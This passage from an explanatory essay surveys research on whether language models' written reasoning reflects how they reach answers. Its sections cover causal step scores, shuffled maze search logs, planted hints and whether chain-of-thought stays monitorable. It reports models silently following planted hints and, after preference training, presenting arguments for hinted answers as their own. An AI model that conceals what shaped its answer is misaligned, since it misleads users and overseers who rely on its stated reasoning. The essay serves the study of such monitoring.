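score = ½ × (|change in confidence, earlier steps intact| + |change in confidence, earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 98 to 96 per cent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 50 to 10 per cent when they aren't. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.40), or 0.21. The step is nearly redundant when the earlier steps are intact, but the model can rely on it heavily when they aren't.

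On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Some of them appeared to be self-checks. When the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check and asked for the answer again, a model might ignore the check and give the wrong answer.

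The score probably overstates how much of the reasoning is decorative, because the model has to answer immediately after each step. Early in a long problem, a model may have almost no confidence in the right answer whether or not the latest step is intact. That step will score close to zero even if everything afterwards builds on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some causal routes.

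Their pruning experiment is a useful check. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and asked it to answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly made it worse. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on pruned traces. Its average trace on the same kind of problem shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. (The paper calls this a 66 per cent reduction, but 66 per cent is roughly what remained.)

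A model may have used a step even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of individual steps can be removed without changing the answer that a judge model produces. But if someone deletes "17 × 4 = 68" from the example, a competent reader can work it out from the lines on either side. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models can also recover the answer from other steps when an important one is missing.

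A model may also reach its answer partway through its reasoning and keep writing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. It often jumped to a high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stayed there. Stopping at the jump shortened traces by up to 55 per cent with a negligible effect on performance. In Zhao and colleagues' data, however, later steps tended to score higher. The two findings are compatible, because a late step that restates the answer is very useful to a model whose earlier steps have been altered, even if the model had settled on that answer long before.

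### Evidence that steps carry the answer

Other results strongly suggest that models do use the steps they write. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested questions that need several linked steps. The experiment replaced the internal activity at a written step with activity that stood for a different fact, then checked whether the model gave the answer that the new fact implied. Qwen3-4B did so in 78.3 per cent of 851 cases, compared with about 9 to 12 per cent when the same kind of change was made at random positions.

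This is the same kind of causal test as swapping Texas for California. Editing the text of the step worked even more often, in 88.2 per cent of cases. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, internal changes became less effective as the chain of steps grew longer, while editing the text remained much more effective. An experiment that only edits the text may therefore overestimate how much a model uses its internal representation of a step.

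The tasks probably explain part of the contrast with the "decorative" steps. In a linked question, each step supplies a fact that the next one needs. Solutions to mathematics problems also contain checks, restatements and abandoned attempts, which a model can often do without.

Zhao and colleagues found a way to change how much a model uses a step without changing the words. They subtracted the average internal activity at low-scoring steps from the average at high-scoring ones and added the resulting direction to the residual stream. They tested this in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, on steps whose altered numbers the model had ignored. At the most effective layer, 55 per cent of its correct answers became wrong, compared with 4 per cent when they added a random vector of the same size. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model (17.6 per cent against 3.5). They counted any wrong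 answer as a success, so the results don't show that the model followed the altered numbers to the answer they implied, but they do suggest that a model's internal state helps determine whether it uses what it has written.

### Traces from the wrong maze

A long reasoning trace in English is hard to check because two readers may disagree about what a step means. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small transformers to find paths through mazes. A search program called A\* first solved each training maze and logged every square it considered. The models learned to write a similar log before giving a path, so a program could check whether every entry followed the rules of the search.

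Models trained on correct logs sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid log. On familiar kinds of maze, a valid log accompanied 97.7 per cent of one model's correct paths and 81.1 per cent of another's. In a separate test on searches longer than those in the model's training data, the figure fell to 51.8 per cent for the hardest group.

The researchers then shuffled the logs so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the log from an unrelated maze. These are the percentages of new mazes that the models solved.

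| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct logs | Logs from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, no loops | Same kind | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Branching, no loops | Long corridors | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Cave-like | Same kind | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Cave-like | Caves dug by a random walk | 62.1 | 95.4 |

A model trained on branching mazes without logs solved only 10 per cent of the first group, so writing a log helped a great deal, even when the log had nothing to do with the maze. None of the models trained on shuffled logs produced a valid log with a correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results when they adapted an existing Qwen model with 8 billion weights.

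Further training with rewards for correct paths didn't reliably improve the logs either. The model trained on cave-like mazes with correct logs improved from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent on mazes of that kind, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the model trained on branching mazes, that share stayed at around 98 per cent. We should expect this when the reward depends only on the path, because training then favours valid logs only if they lead to more correct paths.

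A nonsensical log might help by giving the model more tokens to compute over. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, a co-author, told the magazine that nothing guarantees a chain of thought has any meaning. The models may also have learned something general about grids from the shuffled logs, such as which squares are neighbours. The comparison with models trained on paths alone can't separate these explanations.

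### Planting a hint

Researchers plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in their explanations, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led a model to use hints more often to earn rewards, the model still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

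Young gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve open reasoning models. Their disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The rates also depended on how the traces were classified, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 traces.

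A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it could also arise because a short answer leaves out most of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

The influence can also come from inside the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting fragments into a model's reasoning, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer, then checking whether the model would acknowledge that they influenced it. As the title indicates, a trace can affect an answer without the model saying so.

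The problem also occurs on ordinary questions with no artificial hints planted in them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to such questions. If a model says yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and gives a different argument each time, it probably chose at least one answer before writing the argument for it. Models trained to reason at length did this less, but still did it.

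### Hints that take work to decode

If a hint gives the answer, the model can use it without writing out any reasoning. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that if using the hint takes a calculation the model can't do in one pass, the model has to write the calculation down, where a reader can see it. They tested only Gemini models.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 60 hard science questions for each model, chosen from those it could usually answer. The simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag near the question. The complex one hid the answer behind a rule, along the lines of "the correct option is the remainder when 7 × 13 + 4 is divided by 4". Some models would pick the hinted option by chance, so the researchers calculated

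excess silent following = rate of following the hint without mentioning it − rate of choosing that option with no hint

For simple hints, this ranged from 3 percentage points in two open models to 38 in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell to nearly zero in most models and to 5 points in GPT-5.5. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though it received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but nearly always mentioned them.

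Dhoot and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the models couldn't follow complex hints without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out may have made them less inclined to follow a bad hint. The researchers also measured how much writing helped each model decode five types of hint. On multi-digit multiplication, writing raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. So whether a problem needs written steps depends on the model as well as the problem.

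Models also tended to write out their decoding when they didn't need to. For every combination of model and hint type, they followed the hint without mentioning it no more than 30 per cent of the time, even where writing made little difference. The researchers suspect that post-training has reinforced this habit, in which case different training could remove it.

Researchers tested published checkpoints of OLMo 3 to find where in training hint-following arises. The model followed simple hints most often after training on example answers, but it was also most open about them at that stage. It often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it was going with the hint anyway. After preference training with DPO, it followed fewer hints but was less likely to mention the ones it followed. It was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present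 it as its own. Later training on rewards reduced hint-following further but did not restore the openness.

This result comes from one model family and one set of questions, so it doesn't show that preference training generally makes traces less faithful to how the model reached its answer. But we would expect this pattern if feedback rewards confident, coherent explanations regardless of where the answer came from.

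### Should anyone call these tokens thoughts?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that readers can't assume a model's written reasoning steps show how it reached its answer. In this position paper, which they presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, they accept that writing the steps improves answers. They speculate that the steps work like an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely whether or not they make sense to a person. Kambhampati compared this in Quanta Magazine to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

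Their strongest argument is about how traces affect users' trust. In one of their group's studies, people who couldn't check the answers trusted a model more when they saw its trace or a summary of it, whether or not the answer was right. They also note that DeepSeek's developers retrained an early version of R1 because its traces mixed English and Chinese. The new traces were easier to read, but the model's answers became less accurate.

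Their argument about the word "aha" is weaker. They say it can't mark a sudden change of internal state, because the only difference on the next pass is one more token in the context. But something in the previous pass made "aha" probable, and the model can use the vectors it computed in that pass at later positions. A change in those vectors could be what a person would call noticing a mistake. Neither the word alone nor their argument shows whether this happened.

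Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical research. He told Quanta Magazine that modern models reason "like a human would", and invited sceptics to read the chain of thought behind OpenAI's solution to a well-known geometry problem. But the text OpenAI had released was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The summary can show that the proof is valid, but it is very poor evidence of the steps the model used to produce the proof.

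A better reply, which the hint experiments support, is that an easy question may tell us little about how much a model uses its writing, because the model can answer without any. When a task exceeds what the model can do in one pass, it relies more on what it writes. The words need not mean to the model what they mean to us, as the shuffled maze logs show. But in Dhoot and colleagues' experiment, the models generally wrote out the decoding in a form that another model could recognise.

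Another reply is that a model that explains its reasoning badly may still be reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how poorly people report their own mental processes, and we don't conclude from those poor reports that the people weren't thinking. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes the middle position that the tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer but don't faithfully explain that process.

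The two sides disagree less than the position paper's title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues say that traces can have interpretable meaning but don't have to, and that they don't object to studying how the tokens help the model. The remaining question is what the model is doing while it writes the traces.

### What an idle trace leaves open

The model that still answers 408 after someone changes 68 to 78 may have copied the key, seen 17 × 24 so often in training that it remembers the product, or calculated 340 and 68 internally and ignored the faulty text. The first two explanations would fit shallow mimicry and the third would be a hidden step, but all three produce the same words and the same answer.

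The maze models raise the same problem. Those trained on shuffled logs solved mazes that weren't in their training data without writing a valid search, so they can't have relied on a stored list of answers. They may have learned to search internally while writing irrelevant tokens, or they may have learned local rules for picking the next square, and their accuracy is consistent with both.

Internal measurements can distinguish these possibilities. In the multiplication example, a researcher could remove the answer key, hold the written working fixed, and look for 340 and 68 in the residual stream before the final answer. If they were there, the model would pass only the read-out test. If replacing the internal 68 with 78 then changed the answer to 418, the model would be using its own intermediate result, whatever it had written. The J-space experiments give some reason to expect this, because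 removing the J-space harmed Claude's mathematics much more when Claude wrote no working. If the replacement had no effect, mimicry would be more likely, though the model might also store the same number elsewhere.
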